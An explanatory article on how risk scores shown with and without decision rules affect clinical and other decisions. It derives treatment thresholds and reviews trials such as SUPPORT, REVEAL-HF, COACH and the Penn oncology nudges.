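# Risk scores with and without decision rules: what changes the decisions people make

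## Risk estimates, thresholds and decision rules

A risk score is a number or category, computed from known features of a case, that indicates how likely an outcome is. Hospitals use scores to estimate the chance of a heart attack or death, courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another offence before trial, and lenders to estimate the chance of default. A decision rule specifies in advance which action to take at each level of risk, such as "treat above 10%". Doctors, judges and officials receive many scores without a decision rule, on the assumption that people who know the risk more accurately will decide better. Researchers in medicine, economics and meteorology have tested that assumption, and AI developers face a similar question when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

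Suppose a patient has a swollen, painful leg. The doctor suspects deep venous thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein that can travel to the lungs and kill, and a score puts the probability of a clot at 15%. Anticoagulant drugs would protect the patient if there is a clot, but they can cause a fatal bleed. About 15 of 100 patients like this one have a clot, but the score doesn't measure how much the drug helps those 15 or harms the other 85, and the choice depends on both. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, worked through a patient of this kind and concluded that treatment is worthwhile above a probability of about 11%, so this patient should have the drug. That threshold assumes that the benefit to a patient with a clot is eight times the harm to a patient without one. If the ratio is five to one, which Habbema thought a doctor might well have to allow for, 15% falls just short of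 the threshold.

### Four ways to use a score

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, sets out four arrangements, ordered by how far the decision relies on the computed risk. In the first, the doctor examines the leg and judges without a score. In the second, the doctor sees only the 15%. In the third, the doctor sees the 15% and a recommendation to prescribe, and may refuse the recommendation, which is called an override. In the fourth, the rule alone determines the prescription from the number. The second and third arrangements are common where the stakes are high. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a lender whose software predicts default and whose policy recommends turning down applicants on the wrong side of a cut-off, though an employee often makes the final decision.

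Albright calls a recommendation the product of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". It is normative because the threshold depends on how a hospital weighs a missed clot against a needless bleed. Two hospitals could use the same score but set their thresholds at 6% and 17%. Their doctors would then receive opposite advice about the patient with the swollen leg, though neither hospital had made an error of prediction. Research on algorithms has often blurred this distinction between prediction and recommendation. Studies of whether an algorithm outperforms a human compare the first arrangement with the fourth. Studies in which people keep their discretion compare the first with either the second or the third, so they don't separate the effect of learning the risk from the effect of receiving advice. To isolate the effect of advice, researchers must compare the second arrangement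 with the third, the comparison Albright looked for in Kentucky's bail courts.

Medicine has its own names for the two middle arrangements. Reilly and Evans (2006), in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*, distinguished prediction rules from decision rules, and later writers speak of assistive and directive formats. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) defines an assistive presentation as one that shows the probability without advice, and a directive presentation as one that recommends an action, with or without showing the probability. Janse, Stel and colleagues (2024), in *When impact trials are not feasible*, prefer the word "decisive" and give the example of an equation that predicts the risk of kidney failure. A practice could use it decisively by referring every patient whose risk exceeds 2% to a kidney specialist, or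 assistively by having doctors weigh the risk along with age and lifestyle. Their "decisive" use is closer to Albright's fourth arrangement than to her third, since the cut-off determines who receives the intervention. This difference is easy to miss in the medical literature, but it matters in practice because a doctor can override a recommendation but not a strict protocol.

There is a reasonable case for each format. A doctor given only a probability is free to use facts that the score omits, such as a previous bleeding ulcer, but must also work out what the number implies for each patient, often in a hurry. A recommendation saves the doctor that effort, but it depends on somebody else's view of the benefits and harms, and the person receiving it may not know what that view was.

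### Deriving the threshold

The threshold is the level of risk at which the preferred action changes. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for it in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the derivation, which needs only school algebra.

Four things can happen. The doctor treats a patient who has the disease, treats one who does not, leaves a sick patient without treatment, or leaves a healthy one alone. Give these results the values U1, U2, U3 and U4, in that order, and let p be the probability of disease. The average value of treating is p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2. The average value of not treating is p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4. Now write B for U1 − U3, the net benefit of treatment to a patient who needs it, and H for U4 − U2, the net harm to a patient who does not. Treating is the better choice when

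p × B > (1 − p) × H

and rearranging this gives

p > H / (H + B).

Suppose that H is 1 and B is 9, in any unit of health. The threshold is then 1/10, or 10%. If 100 patients who each have a 10% risk are treated, the ten who are sick gain 9 units each and the ninety who are healthy lose 1 unit each, so the total gain and the total loss are both 90. At a 15% risk, the gain is 135 and the loss is 85. At 6%, the gain is 54 and the loss is 94. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the choice of unit doesn't affect it.

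For the patient with a suspected clot, Habbema uses short-term death rates of 10% with an untreated clot, 2% with a clot treated with the drug, 1% with the drug but no clot, and zero with neither. So B is 8 and H is 1, and the threshold is one in nine, the 11% above. He then varied the ratio of B to H from 15:1 to 5:1, which moved the threshold from about 6% to about 16%. The analysis favours no treatment below that range and treatment above it. Within the range, he would give more weight to considerations other than short-term mortality.

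One can also use the formula in reverse, to infer how doctors weigh benefit against harm from the probability at which they treat. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from a volume on assessing diagnostic technology, describes patients with a suspected clot in the lung who are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. It reports that many physicians would start anticoagulants in such a patient when the probability of a clot is as low as 5 to 10%. Doctors who treat at those probabilities are acting as if the benefit of treating a patient with a clot were 9 to 19 times the harm of treating one without.

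Doctors seldom choose only between treating and not treating. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended the method to cases where a further test is available, which gives two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment if the risk is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and otherwise order the test and act on its result. Habbema's patient could have venography, an X-ray of the veins that gives an almost certain diagnosis but, he assumes, kills 0.2% of those who undergo it. On his figures the two thresholds are 2.5% and 80%. The patient's 15% risk lies between them, so when venography is an option, the doctor should order it rather than give the drug or reassure the patient.

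Weather forecasters derived the same rule from the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922. In this model, a user can pay a cost C for protection or go without and suffer a loss L if bad weather comes. Protection always costs C, while going without costs p × L on average, so the user should protect whenever p exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio. This is equivalent to the medical threshold, with the harm of acting needlessly (H) equal to C and the benefit of acting when needed (B) equal to L − C, so that H + B equals L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use a cost one tenth of the loss, which gives a threshold of 10%, as in the example with H = 1 and B = 9.

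Some scores give the chance of a future event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a heart attack, rather than the chance that the patient has a disease today. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that, for these scores, the classic formula counts the event twice, once in the probability and once in the values. Every patient who takes the drug bears its harm, including those it saves, and the drug usually prevents only a fraction of the events. Treatment is worthwhile when the risk multiplied by that fraction exceeds the harm, so the threshold is the harm divided by the fraction. If a drug halves the risk of a heart attack and causes an equally bad side effect in 2% of those who take it, it is worth taking above a risk of 4%. For a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack, the threshold is 8%.

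That last patient's case raises the question of whose threshold a decision rule should use. Richardson argues that nobody can choose a suitable threshold for a user without knowing that user's costs and losses. The ratios of cost to loss he collects from earlier studies range from 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and are 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the chance of frost is 6%, the orchard owner should protect the trees, but the roads should not be gritted. A single recommendation to both would be wrong for one of them. Richardson's calculations for rainfall forecasts also show that a wider range of users benefit when each applies their own threshold. This is the best argument for giving users a bare probability. It is strongest where users differ in what they stand to lose and know their own costs, which is more plausible for a firm that buys forecasts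 every day than for a busy doctor.

The formula also separates two ways an algorithm could change a decision. A score can change the decision-maker's estimate of p, while a recommendation can change the threshold without changing that estimate, either by giving a threshold to someone who had none or by changing the consequences of a mistake for that person. Albright favours the second explanation for the Kentucky judges, arguing that a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if things go wrong.

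### Calibration

This reasoning holds only if the stated probabilities are accurate. A score is well calibrated if its stated risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. Suppose a score gives a 15% risk for a group of patients of whom only 8% have a clot. If B is 9 and H is 1, a doctor who applies the 10% threshold will treat them all, doing 72 units of good and 92 of harm per 100 patients. A badly calibrated score can therefore do more damage with a decision rule than without one, because more people will act on it.

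Calibration can fail when a score moves to a new hospital. Kappen and colleagues tested a model for predicting postoperative nausea on patients in Utrecht and found a calibration slope of 0.57, where 1 is ideal. The predictions were too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. After they re-estimated the model's weights and added a term for patients who go home the same day, the slope rose to 1.00. Discrimination, the ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not, improved much less, from 0.62 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Good calibration does not ensure good discrimination, since a model that assigned every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank them.

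### When a score should change nothing

Suppose that, with the same 10% threshold, a doctor guesses that a patient's risk is 25% before seeing any score. If the score then comes back at 15%, the doctor learns that the risk is well below the guess but should still treat. A score of 6% would change the decision, because it is below the threshold. Palmer and Richardson quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy as saying that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions. In the threshold model, a forecast does this only when it moves the doctor's estimate across the threshold.

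*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* applies the same principle to ordering tests. About 90% of men with typical angina, a characteristic chest pain brought on by exertion, have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that probability to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would begin drug treatment at a probability well under 76%, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

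When a study finds that doctors given a score prescribe as before, there are therefore at least three possible explanations. The doctors may have ignored the score. They may have already known the risk, from experience or from the facts used to calculate it. Or they may have revised their estimates without crossing a threshold, like the doctor who went from 25% to 15%. If they ignored the score, a clearer display or an explicit recommendation might help. If they already knew the risk, displaying it more accurately won't help, though a recommendation could still matter if their thresholds differ from those the hospital would choose. If they revised their estimates without crossing a threshold, they may have used the score correctly but been given it for patients whose treatment was never in doubt.

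Researchers can tell these apart if they first ask for the decision-maker's own estimate, but few do. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* did so, using written cases. Clinicians' estimates were higher than the model's probability in 56% of responses, lower in 21%, and within a quarter of it in 23%. So, at least for influenza, the clinicians did not already know what probability the model would give. They then changed 295 of 570 decisions, but they had received a home test result along with the model's probability, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the model.

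An average can also stay the same when individual decisions change in opposite directions. Janse and colleagues describe work by Bhachu and colleagues, who compared British guidelines for referring kidney patients with a rule based on the five-year risk of kidney failure. Among 39,476 patients, the risk-based rule would have added 3,483 referrals and removed 2,386. Total referrals would have risen by 1,097, equal to under 3% of the patients, but the decision would have changed for 5,869 patients, or about 15%. A study that counted only total referrals would have missed most of these changes. For this reason, Kappen and colleagues advise analysing the effect of a score separately at different levels of predicted risk.

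### Effects on action and effects on outcome

An effect on action is a change in what the decision-maker does, such as prescribing, admitting or releasing. An effect on outcome is a change in what happens afterwards, such as illness, death or rearrest. A change in action may not change the outcome. For example, extra treatment may go to patients who did not need it, it may not work well, or patients may not take it. In the first Utrecht trial, anaesthetists who saw a risk score without a decision rule gave more anti-nausea drugs, but their patients were sick about as often as before.

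Effects on outcomes are also much harder to detect than effects on actions. If 20% of patients would have a complication, a drug prevents a quarter of complications, and a score leads doctors to give the drug to 10 more patients in every 100, prescribing rises by ten percentage points, which a study of moderate size would detect. Complications fall by half a point, from 20% to 19.5%, which only a very large study would detect. When a study finds a clear change in action but no change in outcomes, the change in action may have done no good, or the study may have been too small to detect the benefit. Sometimes the change in action is itself the aim, and an unchanged outcome counts as success, as when judges release more defendants and rearrests do not rise.

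### What each study design can establish

In a randomised trial, cases are randomly assigned to come with or without a score, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. If decisions differ between the groups by more than chance would produce, that difference is the effect of the score. When patients are randomised individually, however, the same doctor treats patients from both groups. After seeing many scores, the doctor may start to judge patients differently even when no score is shown, and the comparison will then understate the effect.

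Cluster-randomised trials deal with this by assigning doctors or hospitals rather than individual patients. Janse and colleagues favour assigning hospitals, since doctors in the same building talk to each other. These trials need larger samples, and when there are few clusters, the groups can differ considerably in the patients they treat. Kappen and colleagues suggest observing every doctor for a period before the trial starts, or having each cluster work for one period without the score and one with it, so that each cluster serves as its own comparison.

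Before-after studies are cheaper but provide weaker evidence. They compare decisions made in the months before and after a score was introduced, so anything else that changed in that time, such as guidelines or staff, could account for the difference. Researchers can partly address this by tracking a second measure that the score should not affect but other changes would. If that measure stays flat while the decisions of interest change, the score is a more likely cause. They can also use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group of cases not covered by the new policy from the change in the group that was. This method works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy.

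Discontinuity designs compare cases just above and below a cut-off. If a recommendation applies up to 13 points and stops at 14, cases at 13 and 14 have nearly the same risk but come with different advice, so a sudden jump in decisions between them is evidence that the advice matters. The estimate applies to cases near the cut-off and may not hold for those far from it. It is also unreliable if something else changes at the same point, such as a label going from "moderate" to "high". If records exist from before the recommendation was introduced, a researcher can measure any earlier jump at the cut-off and subtract it, as Albright does.

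Other methods do not observe real decisions. In a survey that Janse and colleagues describe, Schutter and colleagues asked 60 Dutch kidney specialists to accept or decline donor kidneys in six hypothetical cases, first without a predicted risk and then with it. The specialists disagreed less and felt more certain once they had the prediction. This shows that a prediction can influence judgement, but not that it would do so in routine practice or that patients would benefit. Decision curve analysis is even further from practice. It calculates how much good a score would do at each possible threshold, assuming that everyone above the threshold receives the treatment.

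A trial can separate the effect of a score from the effect of a recommendation only if some decision-makers receive the score alone and others receive the same score with advice. Kappen and colleagues reviewed the medical literature in 2018 and found a widespread belief that directive formats, which recommend an action, work better. Apart from their own two studies in Utrecht, they found no direct comparison of the two formats for one model in one setting.

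## Estimates of the chance of death shown to hospital doctors

A patient's chance of dying within the next few months affects whether doctors should attempt resuscitation if the heart stops and whether the patient can safely go home. If doctors misjudge that chance, an accurate estimate should improve their decisions. Researchers have tried showing doctors the estimate alone, and have also tried building it into a rule or a prompt.

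### The SUPPORT trial

The Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT) enrolled 9,105 adults at five American teaching hospitals. Each had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, and 47% died within six months. Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995) reported the results in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*.

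The researchers spent two years only observing, and followed 4,301 of these patients. Only 47% of the doctors knew when a patient wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Among patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. For half of the conscious patients who died in hospital, families reported moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

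In the controlled phase, the researchers randomised the remaining 4,804 patients and their doctors by specialty group, with 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. Doctors in the intervention group received an estimate of the patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, and predictions of how the patient would fare after CPR and how disabled the patient would be in two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, the family, the doctor and the hospital staff to ask what the patient wanted, explain the likely outcomes, draw attention to pain and encourage people to plan ahead. The estimates were assistive because the intervention, as Connors and colleagues describe it, set no chance of survival at which a doctor should raise the question of resuscitation or reconsider intensive care.

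None of the targeted outcomes improved. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their wishes about CPR, compared with 37% in the control group. The adjusted ratio for the incidence or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders was 1.02, where 1 means no difference. The ratio for days spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.07, which makes a large reduction unlikely. The ratio for reported pain was 1.15, which if anything suggests more pain. Use of hospital resources did not fall.

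The least clear of these results is for doctors' knowledge of which patients did not want resuscitation. The ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.49, which is compatible with no change or with a worthwhile gain. If the gain was real, doctors learned more about their patients' wishes but still did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier. Connors and colleagues concluded that better communication may not be enough to change established practice, and that "more proactive and forceful measures may be needed".

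### Explanations for SUPPORT's failure

The result provoked years of argument. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted the explanations that other writers had offered by the end of 1998 into eleven kinds. Some writers blamed the trial, saying that the sample of patients was biased against finding an effect, that staff did not carry out the intervention as designed, that the intervention needed more years or an earlier start with each patient, or that the researchers measured the wrong outcomes. Others said that the trial should have worked through primary care physicians, that it wrongly treated resuscitation as a yes-or-no matter, or that usual care had no serious flaw to correct.

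Three of the explanations that Lynn and colleagues list come close to blaming the lack of a decision rule, though none says so directly. Some critics thought that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses, others called the intervention "too polite", and others thought that it presented its information ineffectively. A threshold would have addressed each complaint. Doctors received a survival estimate for every day up to six months, but nothing marked the point at which to act. With an agreed cut-off, the nurse could have told the doctor that a patient had passed it, which is harder to dismiss than a set of percentages. That SUPPORT failed because it lacked a rule is still an interpretation, and the trial cannot confirm it because it did not test one.

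Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the eleven explanations and judged each inadequate to account for the failure. Four of the ten reviewers, including Lynn, had been SUPPORT investigators. Those four knew the trial well and had some reason to defend how it was carried out, though they were hardly defending the idea behind it. The reviewers worked from published criticism and had no new experiment to draw on. Even if each explanation is inadequate on its own, several together might account for the failure.

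The eleventh explanation, left to a companion paper, is that SUPPORT's whole approach was mistaken because improving decisions patient by patient is the wrong way to improve the care of seriously ill people in hospital. If that is correct, giving individual doctors a threshold might also have failed, and hospitals would have to change what happens when nobody makes a decision.

### A mortality alert for heart failure

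SUPPORT tested its estimates together with help from a nurse. REVEAL-HF, a trial at Yale, came closer to testing an estimate alone. In *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022) tested whether showing clinicians a patient's risk of dying within a year would improve treatment and reduce deaths and readmissions. They randomised 3,124 adults hospitalised with heart failure, 1,590 to an alert in the electronic health record and 1,534 to usual care.

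Accounts differ on whether the alert included links to treatment guidelines. In the trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Risk EValuation And Its Impact on ClinicAL Decision Making and Outcomes*, the investigators hypothesised that prognostic alerts "along with links to guidelines" would reduce deaths and readmissions, but the entry's description of the alert mentions only a pop-up with the patient's prognosis. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported that the alert displayed the estimated risk of death at 12 months above a colour-coded bar with five categories. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) lists these as very low (under 5%), low, medium, high and very high (over 50%). Clinicians could reply that the estimate was appropriate, too high or too low, or that they were not sure. Neither report mentions a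 link or a recommended treatment. The links may have been dropped before the trial began. Even if they were present, they would only have shown doctors where to look for advice, without recommending what to do for a patient with, say, a 35% risk.

The alert made no detectable difference. In the alert group, 38.9% of patients died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge, compared with 39.3% in the usual-care group. Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022) reports no difference in heart failure drugs prescribed at discharge, implanted defibrillators or referrals to palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress in serious illness. Poor prediction probably doesn't explain the result, because the model's discrimination was 0.74, about the same as in the team's earlier validation.

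### Alert fatigue and other objections

Tariq Ahmad, the Yale cardiologist who led the trial, acknowledged to The Hospitalist that doctors' inattention to the alert might have contributed to the result. Clinicians get so many warnings from electronic records that many close them without reading them, a habit researchers call alert fatigue. Harriette Van Spall of McMaster University, the invited discussant when Ahmad presented the trial, said that many clinicians find such alerts more annoying than informative, and that nobody knows what proportion pay attention to them.

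The trial's own alerts can't have caused much of this fatigue. According to AJMC, the median clinician saw five of them, in a trial that recruited for about fifteen months. The median patient generated nine, so the information was hard to miss entirely. 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1 year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* reports that when the alert asked clinicians for their view of the estimate, 63.6% were "not sure", 29.3% thought it appropriate, 5.3% too low and 1.7% too high. Some of those who chose "not sure" may really not have known, but choosing it was presumably also a quick way to dismiss the alert.

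If inattention was the main cause, REVEAL-HF provides little evidence on whether doctors can use a bare estimate, and they might also have missed a recommendation in the same box. Van Spall raised two further objections, which apply even if every doctor read every alert. The Hospitalist reported that nearly 75% of the patients had a low or very low predicted risk, so the estimate gave doctors little reason to do more for them. Most patients also had the form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. For that form, she said, there were "no treatments for which a risk score would change therapy". Only 23% of patients had the markedly weakened pumping for which most of the drugs in question were developed.

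Her objections fit the threshold model well, since the preferred action for heart failure drugs was the same at every level of risk. The investigators had noted in the registry that guidelines did not recommend using risk to choose treatment, for lack of evidence, so a doctor who read "40%" and prescribed exactly as before was following the guidelines. Referral to palliative care is a better test because it plausibly depends on prognosis, but only about 6% of the trial's patients fell into the two highest risk categories. In the high-risk category, doctors referred 15.6% of the alert group and 23.4% of the usual-care group. In the very high category, they referred 40% and 50%. The alert group had lower referral rates in both categories, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

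Ahmad drew a firmer conclusion, telling Healio that risk scores will matter only if researchers attach recommendations to them, because otherwise "clinicians do not know what to do with this information". The trial's results are consistent with that, but no group of doctors saw the same risk with a recommendation. The results therefore can't show whether doctors didn't know what to do, paid little attention to the estimates, or correctly judged that there was nothing to change.

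A second Yale trial, PROMPT-HF, did use a directive alert, which told clinicians which of the recommended heart failure drugs an outpatient could be taking but was not. I.M. Matters (2022), a publication for American internists, reports that 36.2% of patients in the alert group had a drug class added or a dose increased, against 26.2% of patients whose clinicians saw no alert. Clinicians accepted the recommendation outright in 25% of cases. In 48% they said they would deal with it later, in 14% they said the patient did not meet the criteria, and in 13% they did not acknowledge the alert. So an alert of this sort can change prescribing appreciably even when clinicians do not accept most of its recommendations outright.

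Comparing the two Yale trials doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation. PROMPT-HF enrolled only outpatients whose hearts pumped weakly, for whom there was a drug to add, while most REVEAL-HF patients had no such drug available. The PROMPT-HF alert also gave advice on drugs without tying it to a predicted risk of death. The trial is good evidence that a specific suggestion can change prescribing in a clinic, but it doesn't establish what the same suggestion would have done in a hospital ward, or what a threshold would have added to the mortality score.

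### Sending low-risk patients home

COACH, a Canadian trial, did connect the estimated risk of death to an action. Doctors often admit patients who come to an emergency department with acute heart failure because their risk is uncertain and there is nowhere to send them for prompt follow-up. Ten Ontario hospitals switched from usual care to a new system at staggered dates, in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Staff then used an algorithm at the point of care to estimate each patient's risk of death. Low-risk patients went home within three days and received standardised care at an outpatient clinic, while high-risk patients stayed in hospital.

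The trial, published in 2022, enrolled 5,452 patients, 2,972 during usual care and 2,480 under the new system. Within 30 days, 12.1% of patients under the new system died or were admitted to hospital for a cardiovascular cause, compared with 14.5% under usual care, or about 24 fewer per 1,000 patients. After adjustment, the hazard was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 1% to 22% lower, so the benefit could be quite small. Over 20 months, the rates were 54.4% under the new system and 56.2% under usual care. Early discharge seems to have been safe, since there were fewer than six deaths or hospital admissions among low- and intermediate-risk patients before the first clinic visit.

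COACH is therefore a rare case in which patients did better after doctors began using a mortality score, but the hospitals introduced the score, the rule and the follow-up clinic together. Clinic staff can adjust drugs and catch a deterioration early, which might have prevented some deaths and admissions even if emergency doctors had kept deciding by judgement alone. Without the clinic, the rule might have done harm by sending people home to wait weeks for an appointment.

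The clinic also changes the right rule for admission. Suppose that admitting a patient who would otherwise deteriorate does nine units of good, and that admitting one who would have been fine does one unit of harm. The threshold for admission is then 10%. If a clinic can rescue many of those who deteriorate at home, admission might do only four units of good, and the threshold rises to 20%. These figures are invented, but the threshold rises whenever a clinic reduces the benefit of admission. In this example, doctors should admit a patient with a 15% risk if their hospital has no clinic, and send the patient home if it has one. To separate the effects of the clinic and the rule, researchers would have to assign some hospitals the clinic without the rule and others the rule without the clinic. They would also need a group with only the score to find out what the rule added to it.

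### Predicted survival in lung cancer

REVEAL-HF could not show whether doctors had taken in the estimate, because it did not compare the doctors' own forecasts before and after they saw it. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with written cases in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. The University of Pennsylvania team sent American oncologists descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer, and 51 of them completed the survey. The cases were a woman likely to live about 21 months, a man likely to live four and a half months, and a woman likely to live nearly three years. The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and start advance care planning, a discussion of the patient's wishes for future treatment. They then read a one-sentence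 forecast from a hypothetical algorithm and answered the same questions again.

Parikh and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of a benchmark based on a published prognostic index. Accuracy rose by 20.9 percentage points with a forecast, from 54.9% to 75.8%, but the gain depended heavily on the forecast's wording. A range in months, such as "18 to 24 months", raised accuracy by 27.4 points, and adding a comparison with the doctor's other patients brought the gain to 33.4 points. The comparison alone, for example that the patient had a poor prognosis relative to the doctor's entire panel, raised accuracy by only 2.0 points. Part of the overall gain comes from the study's design, because the range in months was centred on the benchmark and a doctor who copied it would be marked as accurate.

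The 51 oncologists, who each judged three cases, changed only two of their 153 answers about advance care planning (1.3%) and one of 153 about palliative care (0.7%). Many of them did revise their estimates of the chance of death, so at least those doctors had not ignored the score or already known what it would tell them. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the new estimates may not have crossed the threshold at which the doctors would change their decisions, that the doctors may have stuck to the answers they had given moments earlier, or that they may have thought they had too little time or staff to offer more.

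The starting figures favour the threshold explanation. For the man with four and a half months to live, 98.0% of the oncologists already recommended advance care planning and 94.1% recommended palliative care, so a better forecast could barely raise either figure. For the woman with the best prognosis, only 43.1% would refer to palliative care, which left ample room for an increase. But the algorithm forecast that she would live 30 to 40 months, which gives an oncologist who reserves referral for patients close to death no reason to refer her. Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, however long they have. These doctors differed from the guidelines in their threshold for acting. A recommendation to refer every patient with advanced disease would have addressed that threshold directly, but the study did not test one.

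### Prompting conversations above a cut-off

The same university's clinics had already tested a prompt on real patients. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 stepped-wedge trial at nine cancer clinics, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The researchers wanted oncologists to hold more serious illness conversations, which are structured discussions of what patients understand about their illness and what they want from treatment.

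Every Thursday an algorithm estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians then received an email showing how many conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how that compared with their colleagues' numbers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients, described as people who might benefit from a conversation. These were the patients with the highest predicted risk, excluding anyone below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider the conversation, unless they had ticked a box to decline the reminder.

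This presentation was almost purely directive. Manz and colleagues describe the list as containing the patient's identity, any earlier conversations and the box for declining, and they don't mention the percentage. Clinicians apparently learned which patients were above the cut-off and what to do about it, but not necessarily the risk. The cap of six also made the threshold vary in practice, since a clinician with a dozen very sick patients in one week would have received the names of only the sickest six.

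The share of encounters with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2% for high-risk patients and from 1.3% to 4.6% for all patients. A fourfold increase is unusual in trials of this kind, but about 85% of encounters with high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation. Manz and colleagues offer several reasons, including that clinicians were short of time, that they held some conversations but did not record them in the right place, and that the algorithm wrongly classified some patients as high-risk.

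Manz and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects of the components, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the cut-off. They suspect that the default text message mattered most. For about a year before the trial, clinicians had been getting weekly emails comparing their conversation rates with those of their peers, and these continued through the control period. The new emails gave feedback in a different form, but comparison with colleagues was not new, so the list and the text messages are somewhat more likely to have caused the rise. However, conversations also rose by nearly two percentage points among patients whom the algorithm had not flagged, and neither the list nor the texts covered them. Clinicians may have become used to thinking about prognosis, as Manz and colleagues suggest, or they may have been responding to an email that counted every conversation.

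*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics to 40 weeks. The effect lasted, with serious illness conversations in 13.5% of high-risk encounters, compared with 3.4% in the control period. Of the patients above the high-risk cut-off, 35.2% died during follow-up, compared with 3.4% of the rest. Among patients who died, 7.5% in the intervention period had received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days, down from 10.4% in the control period. Rates of hospice enrolment, intensive care and death in hospital did not change.

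The chemotherapy result needs some caution. It rests on 24 control patients who received late treatment. The raw figures imply odds about 30% lower under the intervention, while the adjusted estimate is 75% lower, so the size of the estimated effect depends heavily on how the analysis allowed for differences between clinics and over time. The reduction was also not statistically significant among the high-risk patients, the group the prompts were aimed at.

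A later, larger trial of prompting suggests that further gains are harder to achieve. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports that, among 4,450 high-risk patients, prompting both clinicians and patients brought only a marginal improvement in recorded conversations. However, the trial compared these prompts with an active control, which went beyond ordinary practice.

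In the vignette study, oncologists recommended advance care planning 81.7% of the time without any algorithm. But in the clinics, before the prompts began, oncologists recorded planning of any kind in only 5.8% of encounters with high-risk patients. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the clinic trial counted single visits and excluded patients who had already had such a discussion, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it. Most of these doctors probably already thought the conversation was a good idea, and a reminder on the morning of the appointment may have worked by reaching them when they could act on that view.

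### Writing down a prognosis in intensive care

In a randomised trial using a hypothetical family meeting, Turnbull, Krall and colleagues (2014) tested whether requiring intensive-care doctors to document a patient's functional prognosis affected their stated intention to discuss withdrawing life support. Because the scenario was written, the trial could measure only what doctors said they would do. *Effect of Documenting Prognosis on the Information Provided to ICU Proxies* (2019) describes a trial in which doctors conducted the meeting.

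In the 2019 trial, 116 intensive-care doctors from 17 American states came to a simulation centre in Baltimore. They read about a patient and then met his daughter, who had to speak for him. As in the other trials, one group received an extra prompt and the other did not. This prompt asked the doctors to record their own estimate of the patient's likely condition in three months, and gave them no computed risk. The researchers expected the prompted doctors to be more open about the prognosis and more willing to offer comfort-focused care, which a professional task force already recommended for patients at high risk of death or severe disability.

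In the prompted group, 68% of doctors told the daughter that her father was sick enough to die, compared with 43% in the other group. In each group, 13% raised the option of comfort-focused care. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups on this measure runs from 13 points lower to 12 points higher, so a modest effect is still possible, but there is no sign of one as large as the effect on disclosure.

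These doctors had thought about the prognosis, written it down and in most cases passed it on, so inattention or ignorance of the risk cannot explain why so few offered the alternative of comfort-focused care. The task force had also published a recommendation, but the prompt did not connect it to the prognosis, for example with an instruction to offer such care to a patient with this outlook. The trial did not test such an instruction, and some of the doctors may have had other reasons to wait, since this was a first meeting with the family.

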